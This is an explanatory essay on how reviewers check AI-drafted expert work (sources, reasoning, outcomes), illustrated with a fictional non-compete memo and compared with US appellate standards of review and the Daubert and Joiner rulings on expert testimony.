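# Checking an AI's sources versus checking its reasoning in the oversight of expert work

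## What it means to check an AI's sources, its reasoning or its result

Lawyers, doctors and researchers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems, mostly large language models, to draft legal memos, clinical notes and research reports. Someone then has to decide whether to rely on the draft, and this work is called oversight. It includes a lawyer reviewing one memo before signing it and a developer scoring thousands of memos to train the next model.

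A checker can examine three things in an AI's work. *Source checking* means confirming that a cited source exists, that it says what the AI claims, and that it supports the sentence citing it. *Reasoning checking* means judging whether each conclusion follows from the sources, facts and earlier steps it rests on. *Outcome checking* means judging whether the final answer is right, or works, regardless of how the AI reached it.

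Suppose a company asks an AI whether it can enforce a non-compete clause, the part of an employment contract that bars a departing employee from working for competitors. The employee is a sales manager called Dana. She, the contract and the cases are all fictional. The AI returns a memo with ten claims, of which four report what a source contains:

1. In *Harlan v. Brightwell*, the state's highest court held that a non-compete binds an employee if it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in length and in territory.
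2. In *Corbin v. Mays*, a court found twelve months a reasonable length for a sales manager who knew her employer's prices.
3. Dana's contract bars her from competing for twelve months in three counties.
4. The contract makes her sales manager for those three counties and gives her the price list.

The other six are inference steps, each a move from stated premises to a further claim:

5. The price list is information the company may legitimately protect.
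6. Dana could use it to help a competitor, so the clause protects that interest.
7. Her job resembles the one in *Corbin*.
8. Twelve months is therefore reasonable.
9. She worked in all three counties, so the territory is reasonable.
10. The clause meets every condition in *Harlan*, so a court would probably enforce it.

Existing grading schemes divide legal answers in a similar way. The scoring instructions in *PLawBench* (2026), a set of legal practice tasks for language models, split each answer into conclusion, statutory basis, case facts and reasoning process, each with its own rubric.

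The example starts with a sound memo and introduces a fault in one place at a time. For outcome checking, it assumes that a court later rules on Dana's clause and the reviewer compares the ruling with the memo.

| Planted error | Does source checking reveal it? | Does reasoning checking? | Does outcome checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cited case does not exist | Yes, with a database search | No | Not if the conclusion is right anyway |
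| A real case does not support the claim | Yes, if the reviewer reads the case | No | Not if the conclusion is right anyway |
| A controlling case is missing | No | No | Yes, but without the cause |
| A faulty inference follows a valid source | No | Yes | Yes, but without the cause |
| The answer is right and the reasoning wrong | Only if the fault lies in a source | Yes | No |

If the AI invented *Corbin v. Mays*, a reader can find that out with a minute or two of searching, without needing a view on non-competes. But a reader who checks only the logic would approve the memo, because claim 8 does follow from *Corbin* as the memo describes it.

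Suppose instead that *Corbin* is real but concerns a ban on contacting former customers. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of commercial legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) call such a citation "misgrounded". They consider it potentially more dangerous than an invented case because a reviewer has to open the decision, understand it, weigh its authority and compare it with the claim. They also distinguish groundedness from correctness, since a tool can state the law accurately but cite an irrelevant case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) includes both nonexistent and unsupportive cases among its five kinds of citation error. Automated checkers also struggle with unsupportive cases. When Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave language models the full text of New York decisions, the models had more trouble noticing that a decision offered no support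 for a claim than that it contradicted one.

In the example of a faulty inference, Dana sold in only a single county, and the other facts stay the same. The clause still covers three counties, and the memo reports both facts accurately. It then argues that the clause is reasonable because *Corbin* upheld one of the same length. Every citation passes, but *Corbin* settled only the length, and *Harlan* also requires a reasonable territory. A careful reader could catch this error without opening a database, by comparing the conclusion with claim 1.

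A bad source claim is often hard to distinguish from a bad inference. *Beyond Ayinde*, a Solicitors Journal article on testing legal research systems, gives the example of a system that finds the leading judgment on a type of anticompetitive rebate and presents the economic test examined there as mandatory in every later case, although other decisions establish that it is not. A strict source checker might flag this as an overstatement of the judgment, but one who confirmed only that the judgment exists and discusses the test would miss the error.

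In the last case, the original facts hold and a court would enforce the clause, but the memo reaches that answer by arguing that Dana signed the contract and signed contracts always bind. The answer is right, but the company will go wrong when it applies the same argument to the next employee, whose clause covers the whole country. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give a similar example from school arithmetic in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Their model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days at six a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and got 12. They call this a trace error, and they single it out because checking against an answer key catches wrong answers but not bad arguments for correct ones.

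### The missing case

Suppose that three years ago the state's highest court held in *Pell v. Ostrander* that a non-compete signed after the job has begun is void unless the employer gave something new in return, such as a raise. Dana signed in her fourth month and got nothing. The AI never found *Pell*, and the memo leaves out the date she signed. Because of these omissions, the memo's conclusion is wrong, even though all four source claims are accurate and all six inferences follow from what the memo includes.

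Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on AI in legal work, separates errors of commission from errors of omission. A reviewer can check an error of commission against the record, but an omission leaves nothing to check, so Williams concludes that the only way to find one is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. That is slightly too strong, because an experienced employment lawyer might remember *Pell*, and a citator, a tool that lists later decisions citing a given case, might show it under *Harlan*. But both routes are part of the research the AI should have done, and both rely on knowledge from outside the memo, which even careful rereading would not supply.

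Experiments have measured the same weakness in AI reviewers. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took notes of medical consultations and made flawed copies, some with a fact removed and others with a fact added or altered. They tested eight designs of AI reviewer, each with access to the transcript. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the reviewers scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the flawed note from the original when the flaw was an addition or alteration, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the instructions did not produce usable detection. Making the AI first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar result for answer keys. Three models from the older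 Qwen2.5 family caught 71 to 86% of the planted wrong entries but only 10 to 38% of the deletions. The model that caught the most deletions also proposed a great many additions that did not belong.

People may be less lopsided. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted errors.

The listing remedy works poorly in law, however. The facts in a consultation can be listed in full because there is a transcript. An AI grader in *DLawBench* (2026), a test built on simulated client interviews, can likewise compare a memo with a separate set of case facts. But nobody has a list of every decision bearing on Dana's clause, and compiling one is the research itself. AI agents, which carry out a task over many actions, pose a related difficulty. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points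 out that their failures may come from a missing action or insufficient evidence. A reviewer then has no clearly invalid step to mark.

### What small risks add up to

Even without omissions, source checking leaves a good deal of risk in place. Give each of the ten claims a 98% chance of being right, and let the chances be independent. The probability that the whole memo is free of error is then

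0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

A reviewer who checks the four source claims perfectly, and corrects whatever she finds, leaves the six inferences as they were:

0.98⁶ ≈ 0.89.

So of a hundred such memos, about eighteen start with at least one error, and about eleven still have one after a flawless source check. A flawless reasoning check alone would leave about eight with an error (0.98⁴, or about 92%, would have none), because each memo has more inferences than sources.

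How errors are split between source claims and inferences matters more than their total. If 90% of source claims and 99% of inferences are right, the memo has a 62% chance of being entirely correct, and perfect source checking raises that to 94%. If 99% of source claims and 95% of inferences are right, perfect source checking raises the chance only from 71% to 74%. A firm therefore needs separate error rates for the two kinds of claim to decide how to divide its reviewers' hours.

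Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the probability of completing *t* steps correctly as *p* to the power *t*, where *p* is the probability of getting each step right. They state the simplifying assumptions that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects itself. Their own experiments contradicted the first assumption. They had models keep a running sum, planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, and found that accuracy on later turns fell as the share of planted mistakes rose. Models that reason at length before answering largely escaped the effect. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found that in puzzles that require exact tracking of a changing state, an error at one step made an error at the next more likely.

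If each claim is still right 98% of the time on average but the errors cluster in the same few memos, more memos are free of errors. At one extreme, two memos in a hundred are wrong throughout and the other ninety-eight are error-free. At the other, no two errors share a memo, and ten claims with a 2% risk each spoil twenty memos in a hundred. The true share of error-free memos must lie between 80% and 98%, so the estimate of 82%, which assumes independence, is near the pessimistic end. (If 98% instead means the chance that a claim is right *given that all the earlier ones were*, the multiplication holds without assuming independence.) This share doesn't measure how bad the flawed memos are. An AI that misreads *Corbin* will probably get claims 7 and 8 wrong as well, and a reviewer who corrects only the citation leaves two inferences resting on a case that no longer supports them.

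The calculation also covers only the claims that the AI wrote down. If there is a one-in-twenty chance, independent of the rest, that the AI has missed a case like *Pell*, the 82% falls to 78% and the 89% falls to 84%.

### Process, outcome and the place of sources

Developers face a similar choice when they train a model. *Process-based oversight* means supervising or rewarding an AI for how it reaches an answer, including its sources and its steps. *Outcome-based oversight* means supervising or rewarding it only for the final result. Outcome-based oversight is much cheaper wherever an answer key exists, because a program can check thousands of answers against it. *OPV* (2025), a paper on verifying long solutions, describes the cost of having people annotate individual steps as prohibitive.

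Many systems mix the two. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI for literature review, places the question-answering system WebGPT in between. Its search strategies came from training on ratings of the final answers, but people had laid out the rest of the procedure step by step.

Checking sources is part of checking an AI's process, because it examines what an answer is based on and leaves open whether the answer is right. But it is only part, since an AI rewarded only for accurate citations could receive full reward even if its conclusion did not follow from them. Source checking also resembles outcome checking in one respect, which is that a reviewer can look up a definite answer, much as a teacher looks up the answer to a sum. A reviewer can find out this way whether *Corbin* exists, but not whether three counties is a reasonable territory.

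Uesato and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using outcome-based feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success and process-based feedback for most others. Expert work tends to lack such a measure. Dana may never leave the company. If she does, the parties may settle, and if they go to court, the ruling will come too late for the decision the memo was meant to inform. A ruling against a memo that concluded "probably" also would not show that the memo was badly argued. Williams adds that lawyers rarely agree on what counts as a correct answer, since it depends on jurisdiction, doctrine and strategy.

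In other fields, outcomes take longer to arrive. Ought describes outcome data for multi-decade forecasts and for policy as between expensive and impossible to gather. The essay's example of a task that people must judge by its process is a literature review on iron supplements. The reader trusts the answer because someone checked whether each study had comparable subjects, was a randomised trial and had an acceptable risk of bias, and excluded those that failed.

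Checking sources is attractive partly because the checker can know less than the author. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei collects tasks that are far easier to verify than to do, such as a sudoku, which takes many attempts to solve but moments to confirm. Citations are similar. Finding *Corbin* among thousands of decisions takes legal skill, but a reviewer who has the finished citation knows exactly where to look and what to look for. A paralegal who could not have written the memo can confirm that the case exists, and can often tell whether the court was discussing non-competes at all. Checking claim 9, however, requires a sense of what judges accept as reasonable, which is much of what the company was paying for.

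The advantage shrinks as the number of citations grows. Wei also lists tasks that are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay, for example, can take longer than writing it. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, count an AI research agent as auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. A lawyer whose tool fails that test has several options, according to Williams. She can decline the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for parts she can verify, or redo the work in full. Or she can verify what is practical, accept the remaining risk and sign. If she signs Dana's memo after checking only the citations, that risk includes six unchecked inferences and whatever the AI failed to find.

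## How appellate courts divide their review between law, fact and the mix of the two

Appellate courts also review other people's reasoned decisions and lack the time to redo all the work. They have to choose which parts to examine afresh and which to leave alone unless something looks badly wrong. The *standard of review* is the degree of deference a court gives to the decision it is reviewing. In US federal courts, it depends on the type of question.

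Suppose the company sues Dana in federal court and a judge hears the case without a jury. The judge has to decide what test a non-compete must pass, which is a question of law. An appellate court gives her answer *de novo review*, deciding the question afresh without deferring to her. She also has to decide in which counties Dana sold, which is a question of fact. The appellate court applies *clear-error review* to that finding and leaves it in place unless firmly convinced that it is mistaken. The judge also makes choices that the law leaves to her, such as whether to accept a brief filed a day late. The appellate court overturns those only for an *abuse of discretion*.

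The clear-error standard comes from Rule 52(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. It covers findings "based on oral or other evidence", so it applies to a finding drawn from invoices as well as one drawn from testimony. The rule also requires the trial judge to state findings of fact separately from conclusions of law, so the appellate court can see what it is reviewing. A finding can have supporting evidence and still be clearly erroneous. The law firm Freeman Law explains in its notes on a leading tax case that the test is whether the entire evidence leaves the reviewing court with a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake. Another firm, Alston & Bird (2018), quotes a Supreme Court opinion that describes this as review with "a serious thumb on the scale" for the trial court.

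When appellate courts review for abuse of discretion, they look more closely at how the judge reached her decision. *Law, Fact, and Appellate Review* (Steinman, 2024) collects rulings in which appellate courts asked whether a judge had ignored a relevant factor, relied on an improper one, or given reasons that did not support the conclusion. A judge who misstates the law automatically abuses her discretion.

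| Question | First decision-maker | Standard | The appellate court reverses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law requires | Trial judge | De novo | It reads the law differently |
| What happened | Trial judge | Clear error | It is firmly convinced that the finding is mistaken |
| What happened | Jury | Sufficiency of the evidence | No reasonable jury could have reached the verdict |
| What happened | Federal agency, in most cases | Substantial evidence | No reasonable person could have reached the finding on the record |
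| A choice the law leaves open | Trial judge | Abuse of discretion | The judge misread the law or weighed the wrong things |
| Whether the facts meet the legal test | Trial judge | De novo or clear error | It depends on the kind of work the question involves |

The deferential standards are hard to tell apart in practice. Steinman quotes Richard Posner, then a federal appellate judge, reporting a suggestion that there are really only two degrees of review, with deference and without. Most of the argument is therefore about the *mixed question* of whether the established facts satisfy the legal test, shown in the last row of the table. In Dana's case, one such question is whether a ban covering three counties is reasonable for someone who sold in all of them.

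### One judgment in three parts

The U.S. Supreme Court set out its present method for reviewing mixed questions in *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018), a bankruptcy case. Lakeridge owed U.S. Bank more than $10 million and owed its sole owner, MBP Equity Partners, another $2.76 million. In 2011 it filed for bankruptcy and proposed a plan that reduced both creditors' rights. U.S. Bank refused. A bankruptcy judge can sometimes approve a plan over such a refusal, but only if another affected class of creditors agrees, and the agreement of an "insider" does not count. MBP was plainly an insider because it owned the company.

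Kathleen Bartlett, who sat on MBP's board, then offered MBP's $2.76 million claim to Robert Rabkin, a retired surgeon, for $5,000. Rabkin bought it and consented to the plan. He and Bartlett were in a romantic relationship, and U.S. Bank argued that this made him an insider too.

The bankruptcy statute lists certain insiders, such as directors and officers, and courts have added others. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appellate court for the western states, treats an unlisted person as an insider only if the relationship is about as close as those on the list and the deal was at less than arm's length, meaning that the parties did not deal with each other as strangers would. The bankruptcy judge found that Rabkin had bought the claim as a speculative investment after adequate checks, and that he and Bartlett lived apart and kept separate finances. The judge concluded that Rabkin was not an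 insider. U.S. Bank wanted de novo review of that conclusion, but the Ninth Circuit reviewed it for clear error and upheld it.

Justice Kagan's opinion for a unanimous Court divided the judgment into three questions. The first was the choice of legal test, a question of law that an appellate court reviews without deference. The second was who did what, when, where, how and why, which are questions of "historical" fact that it reviews for clear error. The third was whether those facts met the test. The standard of review for this question depends on which court is better placed to answer it, and that depends on whether the answer takes mainly legal or mainly factual work. Appellate judges should usually decide afresh when the work involves developing a broad legal standard in a way that will guide later cases, and defer when it involves weighing evidence and judging credibility in circumstances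 unlikely to recur.

Whether Rabkin was an insider sounds like a legal question, but under the Ninth Circuit's test it depended on whether the facts showed an arm's-length deal, meaning that Rabkin had bought the claim as a stranger would have. Kagan called that "about as factual sounding as any mixed question gets". She then asked how much legal work the arm's-length test requires. Courts had used the phrase for years without elaborating on it, so a new appellate decision about Rabkin would give later courts very little guidance. The Court therefore held that clear-error review was correct.

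Under the ruling, appellate courts still review legal errors de novo, such as a bankruptcy judge misunderstanding what "arm's length" means or inventing a new test for it. They can also refine the standard if bankruptcy judges start to apply it inconsistently, but they may not simply re-decide an ordinary case. The Court noted an exception for constitutional questions, where it has often preferred de novo review even if the work is mostly factual, because appellate courts define the limits of a constitutional standard case by case.

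Justice Sotomayor, joined by three other justices, agreed with all of this but doubted the Ninth Circuit's test, which the Court had taken as given because it had declined to review whether the test was right. That test determined what the mixed question was, and therefore which standard of review applied. A director on the statutory list remains an insider however fairly he bargains, and Sotomayor asked why one arm's-length deal should clear someone who is just as close to the company. She suggested that a court might instead compare the person with the listed insiders and ignore the deal, or treat the deal as one piece of evidence about the whole relationship. Either approach could involve more legal work and lead to de novo review, and Rabkin might well have lost under either. Bartlett had approached nobody else, and there was no evidence that they had haggled over the price.

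A reviewer who accepts the wrong test may also apply the wrong standard of review and defer on a question she should have decided herself. *Lakeridge* prevents this only if someone challenges the test as a separate question of law.

### Inferences from facts that nobody disputes

Clear-error review protects the factual inferences a trial court draws, as well as raw observations such as what a witness saw. The U.S. Supreme Court applied it this way in *Commissioner v. Duberstein* (1960). A businessman had passed useful information to a corporation, which gave him a Cadillac and deducted the cost as a business expense. If the car was a gift, he owed no income tax on it. The Tax Court concluded that it was not a gift, an appellate court reversed, and the Supreme Court reinstated the Tax Court's conclusion because it was not clearly erroneous. The parties did not really dispute what had happened,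 only what the events showed about why the corporation gave him the car. According to Freeman Law, the decision expressly extends the clear-error rule to factual inferences from undisputed basic facts.

A companion case shows how much this can matter. A man named Stanton received payments from a church corporation when he resigned as its comptroller, and the trial judge, Byers, ruled that they were a gift. The Second Circuit reversed, but the Supreme Court sent the case back for "new and adequate" findings. Byers wrote detailed findings and reached the same conclusion, and the Second Circuit affirmed in *United States v. Stanton* (1961). Its chief judge, Lumbard, thought Byers should have drawn the opposite inference from the undisputed facts, but he voted to affirm because the Supreme Court had told him that his review was restricted.

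In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court confirmed that under Rule 52(a), a trial judge's choice between two permissible views of the evidence cannot be clearly erroneous. This holds even if the judge relied on documents or inferences from other facts and did not have to decide which witnesses to believe. The trial judge had found that a city passed over a woman for a job because of her sex. An appellate court read the same record differently, but the Supreme Court restored the finding.

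The underlying idea is much older than Rule 52. *Appellate Standards of Review Then and Now* (Morissette, 2017) traces it to *Bushell's Case* of 1670. English law then allowed jurors to be punished severely for a false verdict, and a judge had jailed a jury for acquitting William Penn. Chief Justice Vaughan ordered a juror's release. He reasoned that a witness swears to what he has seen or heard, but a juror swears to what he can infer from it, and two honest people can infer opposite things from the same testimony. Morissette, an appellate judge, sees in the case a shift away from treating every judicial mistake as a kind of wrongdoing.

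Appellate courts scrutinize some inferences more closely than others. They defer to a trial court's inference about what someone intended, but not to its inference about what a statute means, although both are reasoning.

### The reasons for deferring

The most familiar reason for deferring to trial judges on questions of fact is that they see and hear the witnesses. When a lawyer asked Bartlett at the hearing whether she had a romantic relationship with Rabkin, for example, the transcript records her answer as "I guess", which she then corrected to yes. The judge who heard her was better placed than a reader of the transcript to decide what the hesitation meant. Steinman adds that, as the Court has recognised, the trial judge also sits through the entire proceeding, while an appellate judge may read only the parts of the transcript that the parties cite.

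Saving time and effort is another reason to defer to the trial judge's findings of fact, even if the evidence is all on paper. *Anderson* reasoned that having appellate judges repeat the trial judge's work would add little accuracy and take a great deal of their time. The parties would also have to argue the same facts again before three more judges.

On questions of law, appellate judges have the advantage. In *Salve Regina College v. Russell* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to let appellate courts defer even to a trial judge's reading of the law of her own state, the kind of law that would govern Dana's contract. The Court observed that trial judges must spend much of their time on witnesses and evidence, while appellate judges sit in panels, receive the record already assembled and can concentrate on the law. An appellate ruling also binds the trial courts below it, so deciding legal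 questions afresh keeps the law uniform.

*Miller v. Fenton* (1985) turned these considerations into a general question of whether one judicial actor is "better positioned" than another to decide an issue. The Court held that federal judges reviewing a state conviction should decide for themselves whether a confession was voluntary. In *Pierce v. Underwood* (1988), it held that appellate courts should defer to the trial judge on whether the government's litigating position had been justified, which determined who paid the lawyers. That question depended on facts so varied and specific to each case that appellate rulings would produce few useful rules.

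A small calculation shows why the clear-error standard asks for a firm conviction and not just for disagreement. Steinman mentions a model in which the appellate court's unusually high confidence has to outweigh the trial court's better odds of being right. Suppose that on some yes-or-no question of fact a trial judge is right 80% of the time, that an appellate panel reading the transcript is right 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the trial judge is

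(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63.

A panel that reversed whenever it disagreed would therefore replace more right answers than wrong ones. But suppose that when the panel is very sure of its view, it is right 95% of the time. If it disagrees with the trial judge in such a case, the judge is right only about 17% of the time, so reversing is more likely to be correct. Reversing and deferring are equally accurate when the panel is as reliable as the trial judge. The figures are invented, and errors are unlikely to be independent when both courts use the same record, but the model shows how a reviewer can add accuracy by deferring in close cases.

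### A test of the reasons: *Bufkin*

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025) applied the *Lakeridge* method in a case where some of these reasons were weak. Joshua Bufkin, an Air Force veteran, sought disability benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder. One doctor diagnosed the disorder, two found he did not have it, and a fourth believed he had it but thought other doctors might disagree. By law, if the evidence for and against a veteran's claim is in "approximate balance", the veteran gets the benefit of the doubt. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, the final level of review within the Department of Veterans Affairs, concluded that the evidence was not in balance. It found one of the negative reports especially persuasive and noted that the doctor who diagnosed the disorder had not seen Bufkin's military or medical records. Bufkin wanted the specialised court that hears appeals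 from the Board to decide for itself whether the evidence was in balance.

The justices refused by seven votes to two. Justice Thomas divided the Board's task into two steps. The first was giving weight to each piece of evidence, which both sides agreed was fact-finding. The second was deciding whether the total was in approximate balance. This was partly legal because "approximate balance" is a legal standard, but it consisted mostly of comparing evidence, so clear-error review applied to it as well. Thomas contrasted it with probable cause, the standard that police must meet for many searches, which appellate courts review de novo. Probable cause is a constitutional standard that depends on what a hypothetical reasonable person would conclude. Courts fill in that idea over many cases, and police can learn from the rulings in advance what they may do, whereas a ruling on the balance of Bufkin's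 medical reports would help hardly anyone else.

Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought that such rulings would help by setting rules for later cases. They could settle whether the evidence is balanced when two doctors support a claim and two oppose it. They could also settle whether it matters that one doctor discovered the condition and the others have just left medical school, or that only some of them examined the patient. Jackson also argued that the usual reasons for deference were missing, because the Board is itself an appellate body without a trial judge's advantages, and the reviewing court is a specialist court that sees such evidence constantly.

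Her second argument is more damaging to the majority's reasoning. Thomas relied on the Board's work in weighing evidence and judging credibility, but deferring to that work makes most sense if the Board could observe something that the next court cannot. The Board was comparing the doctors' opinions and letters from Bufkin's family, which a reviewing court could also read. Deference still saves the reviewing court from weighing the file again, but that alone is a weaker justification than the one *Lakeridge* gave for deferring to a judge who had heard Bartlett and Rabkin testify.

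### When a statute sets the standard

Congress can also set the standard of review. In *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a man from El Salvador had applied for asylum with his wife and child. He testified that a hitman had shot two of his half-brothers in 2016 and vowed to kill the whole family. The family moved several times, men repeatedly threatened him, and one assaulted him when he visited his hometown. The immigration judge believed him but held that this did not amount to "persecution". Under the precedent the judge applied, death threats count as past persecution only if they are menacing enough to cause significant actual suffering or harm.

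When the case reached the Supreme Court, nobody disputed the facts, and the family had not challenged the legal test. The only remaining question was whether the facts met the test. A unanimous Court held that appellate courts must apply *substantial-evidence review* even to that question, leaving the agency's finding in place if a reasonable person could have reached it on the record.

The statute makes "administrative findings of fact" conclusive unless any reasonable adjudicator would have to conclude the opposite. The family argued that applying a legal standard to agreed facts is not a finding of fact. Jackson, this time writing for the Court, accepted that the question was mixed but relied on history. In *INS v. Elias-Zacarias* (1992), the Court had deferred to the agency's whole determination, including whether the applicant's account met the legal standard. Congress rewrote the statute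 four years later in similar words, and its other changes mostly restricted review. The Court therefore read the new text as adopting the old practice. It left aside *Loper Bright* (2024), which curtailed courts' deference to agencies' legal interpretations, because that decision does not apply where a statute itself requires deference. The government agreed that courts still review de novo purely legal questions about what counts as persecution.

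Valdez (2026), in *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens' Access to Judicial Review*, objects that *Elias-Zacarias* concerned a different element of asylum. The issue there was whether the persecutors acted because of the applicant's political opinion, which is a factual question about motive. Whether threats are grave enough to be persecution is closer to a question about the meaning of a word. Valdez goes too far in writing that the Court found this second question strictly factual, since the opinion calls it mixed, but the objection to using *Elias-Zacarias* as precedent doesn't depend on that.

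Valdez notes that six federal appellate courts had reviewed the legal part of the question de novo, while five had deferred throughout. But the U.S. Supreme Court cited decisions from all six as examples of courts that had not carefully separated the legal and factual parts and had sometimes deferred on the entire question. The immigration agency follows a stricter rule in its own appeals. The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* cites a decision two months later in which the Board of Immigration Appeals reviewed an immigration judge's factual findings for clear error, decided de novo whether the expected mistreatment was torture, and took away protection that the judge had granted.

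### Objections to sorting questions by type

Judges have called the line between law and fact "vexing", "elusive" and "slippery", and Steinman argues it is the wrong thing to look for. His main example is *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google had copied about 11,500 lines of Oracle's Java code for its Android phones, and a jury found this was "fair use", a defence to copyright infringement. The Supreme Court held that appellate courts must defer to the jury on the underlying facts, but that the ultimate question of fair use involves mainly legal work and gets de novo review. It then ruled for Google.

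The Court's reasoning relied on the premise that Google took only what it needed to let programmers use their existing skills, and the Court accepted a key part of that premise because the jury could have found it. Steinman argues that if the jury had found for Oracle, the same deference would have obliged the Court to assume that Google took more than it needed, or could have written its own code. It would then have been hard to call the copying fair. Steinman concludes that a review whose result depends so heavily on the first decision is de novo in name only. The supposed facts also involved a judgment about fairness, unlike the colour of a traffic light, because saying that someone took more than he needed comes close to saying that he acted unfairly.

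His second criticism also applies to *Lakeridge*. He argues that no question is legal or factual by nature, because an appellate court can always choose to state a general rule about it. He proposes a single procedure for every case. The appellate court first states whatever general rules it thinks the question needs, without deferring to the trial court, and corrects a decision that broke them. Once it has no more rules to state, it defers and reverses only if it has a firm conviction of error or can identify a specific defect in the trial court's reasoning or process.

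*Bufkin* shows the appeal of Steinman's proposal. If the reviewing court thought that a doctor who has examined the patient normally outweighs one who has not, it could announce that rule and send back a decision that ignored it, without first settling whether "approximate balance" is a legal or a factual idea. But the proposal only moves the difficulty, because a judge who wants to reverse can phrase a disagreement with one result as a general rule. It would also change less than it appears to, because *Lakeridge* already lets appellate courts correct legal errors and refine a standard under deferential review. The two approaches differ mainly when a court has labelled a question legal and prefers the other answer, but has no new rule to state. Current doctrine allows the court to reverse, and Steinman would not.

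### Two rules that look to the result

An appellate court does not always reverse when it finds an error. Under the *harmless error* rule, it disregards a mistake that did not affect the parties' substantial rights. If Dana's judge wrongly admits a colleague's email about where she sold, but her own sales records show the same three counties, the judgment stands. Congress has also told the court that reviews veterans' claims to take account of this rule, and the U.S. Supreme Court has held that the rule works much the same way there as in ordinary civil cases.

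Under *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), a criminal case, judges applying the harmless-error rule must ask whether the error itself substantially influenced the outcome. It is not enough that the remaining evidence supports the verdict, so they also have to assess how the jury probably reasoned. A few defects, such as a biased judge, require reversal however strong the evidence was, because they undermine the whole proceeding.

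Under the other rule, an appellate court may affirm a correct judgment on any ground the record supports, even if the trial judge relied on a mistaken one. Sending the case back just so the judge could enter the same judgment for a better reason would waste time. But the court cannot affirm on a ground that depends on a fact only a jury could find if no jury has found it. The rule also does not cover discretionary agency decisions, which courts may uphold under the *Chenery* doctrine only for the reasons the agency gave.

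The eighteenth-century judge Lord Mansfield is supposed to have gone further. Morissette repeats Mansfield's advice to a colonial governor to decide as justice seemed to require but never give reasons, since the judgments would probably be right and the reasons would certainly be wrong. Modern appellate courts can tolerate a trial judge's wrong reasons partly because they publish their own. If a trial judge enforced Dana's clause on the ground that signed contracts always bind, an appellate court could uphold the judgment because the clause meets the conditions in *Harlan*. Its opinion would also reject the trial judge's argument, so that nobody uses it to enforce another employee's clause that covers the whole country.

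## How judges check experts who know more than they do

A trial judge who must decide whether a toxicologist's reasoning is good enough for a jury to hear knows far less about poisons than the toxicologist does. Judges who review the decisions of specialised government agencies face much the same difficulty. Appellate judges who review a ruling on Dana's contract do not, because they know at least as much law as the judge who made it.

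### Method and conclusion

For decades many American courts used the *Frye* test, which admitted a scientific technique only if scientists in the field generally accepted it. The Supreme Court abandoned that test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children with serious birth defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for morning sickness. The company's expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies and found none that linked the drug to birth defects in humans. The children's experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure, and an unpublished reanalysis of the human data.

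Under *Daubert*, the trial judge must assess whether the reasoning or method behind expert testimony is scientifically valid and whether it fits the facts of the case. She can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it goes wrong, what standards control its use, and how widely scientists accept it. Her focus must be "solely on principles and methodology", not on the conclusions. A judge who doesn't know whether the drug Bendectin harms a foetus can still find out whether anyone has tested the technique an expert used to conclude that it does.

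Four years later, the Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) made the line between method and conclusion much less sharp. Robert Joiner was an electrician in Thomasville, Georgia, whose job involved reaching into the fluid that cooled the city's transformers. In 1983 the city found that some of the fluid contained PCBs, toxic chemicals that Congress had largely banned. Joiner developed small-cell lung cancer in 1991. He had smoked for about eight years and had a family history of lung cancer, so he claimed only that the PCBs had "promoted" the disease. One of his experts thought it more likely than not that smoking and PCBs were both causally linked to the cancer. Another testified that the materials Joiner worked with had caused it or contributed significantly to it.

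The experts had inferred this from studies of mice and from four studies of human populations.

| Subjects | Finding | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Infant mice | Tumours after massive injected doses of PCBs | Joiner was an adult with far less exposure and a different cancer |
| Workers at an Italian capacitor plant | More lung cancer deaths than expected | The researchers saw no grounds for blaming exposure at the plant |
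| Workers at a Monsanto PCB plant | Somewhat more lung cancer deaths | The increase was not statistically significant, and the researchers suggested no link |
| Norwegian cable workers | A significant increase in lung cancer deaths | The exposure was to a mineral oil, and the study did not mention PCBs |
| People in Japan exposed to PCBs | A significant increase in lung cancer deaths | They had also swallowed toxic rice oil and met other possible carcinogens |

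The trial judge excluded the experts. An appellate court reversed her, partly because she had drawn different conclusions from the research than the experts had, and Joiner defended that reversal with *Daubert*'s sentence about methodology. Chief Justice Rehnquist replied that "conclusions and methodology are not entirely distinct from one another". He wrote that experts often extrapolate from data, but that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so, and may conclude that there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

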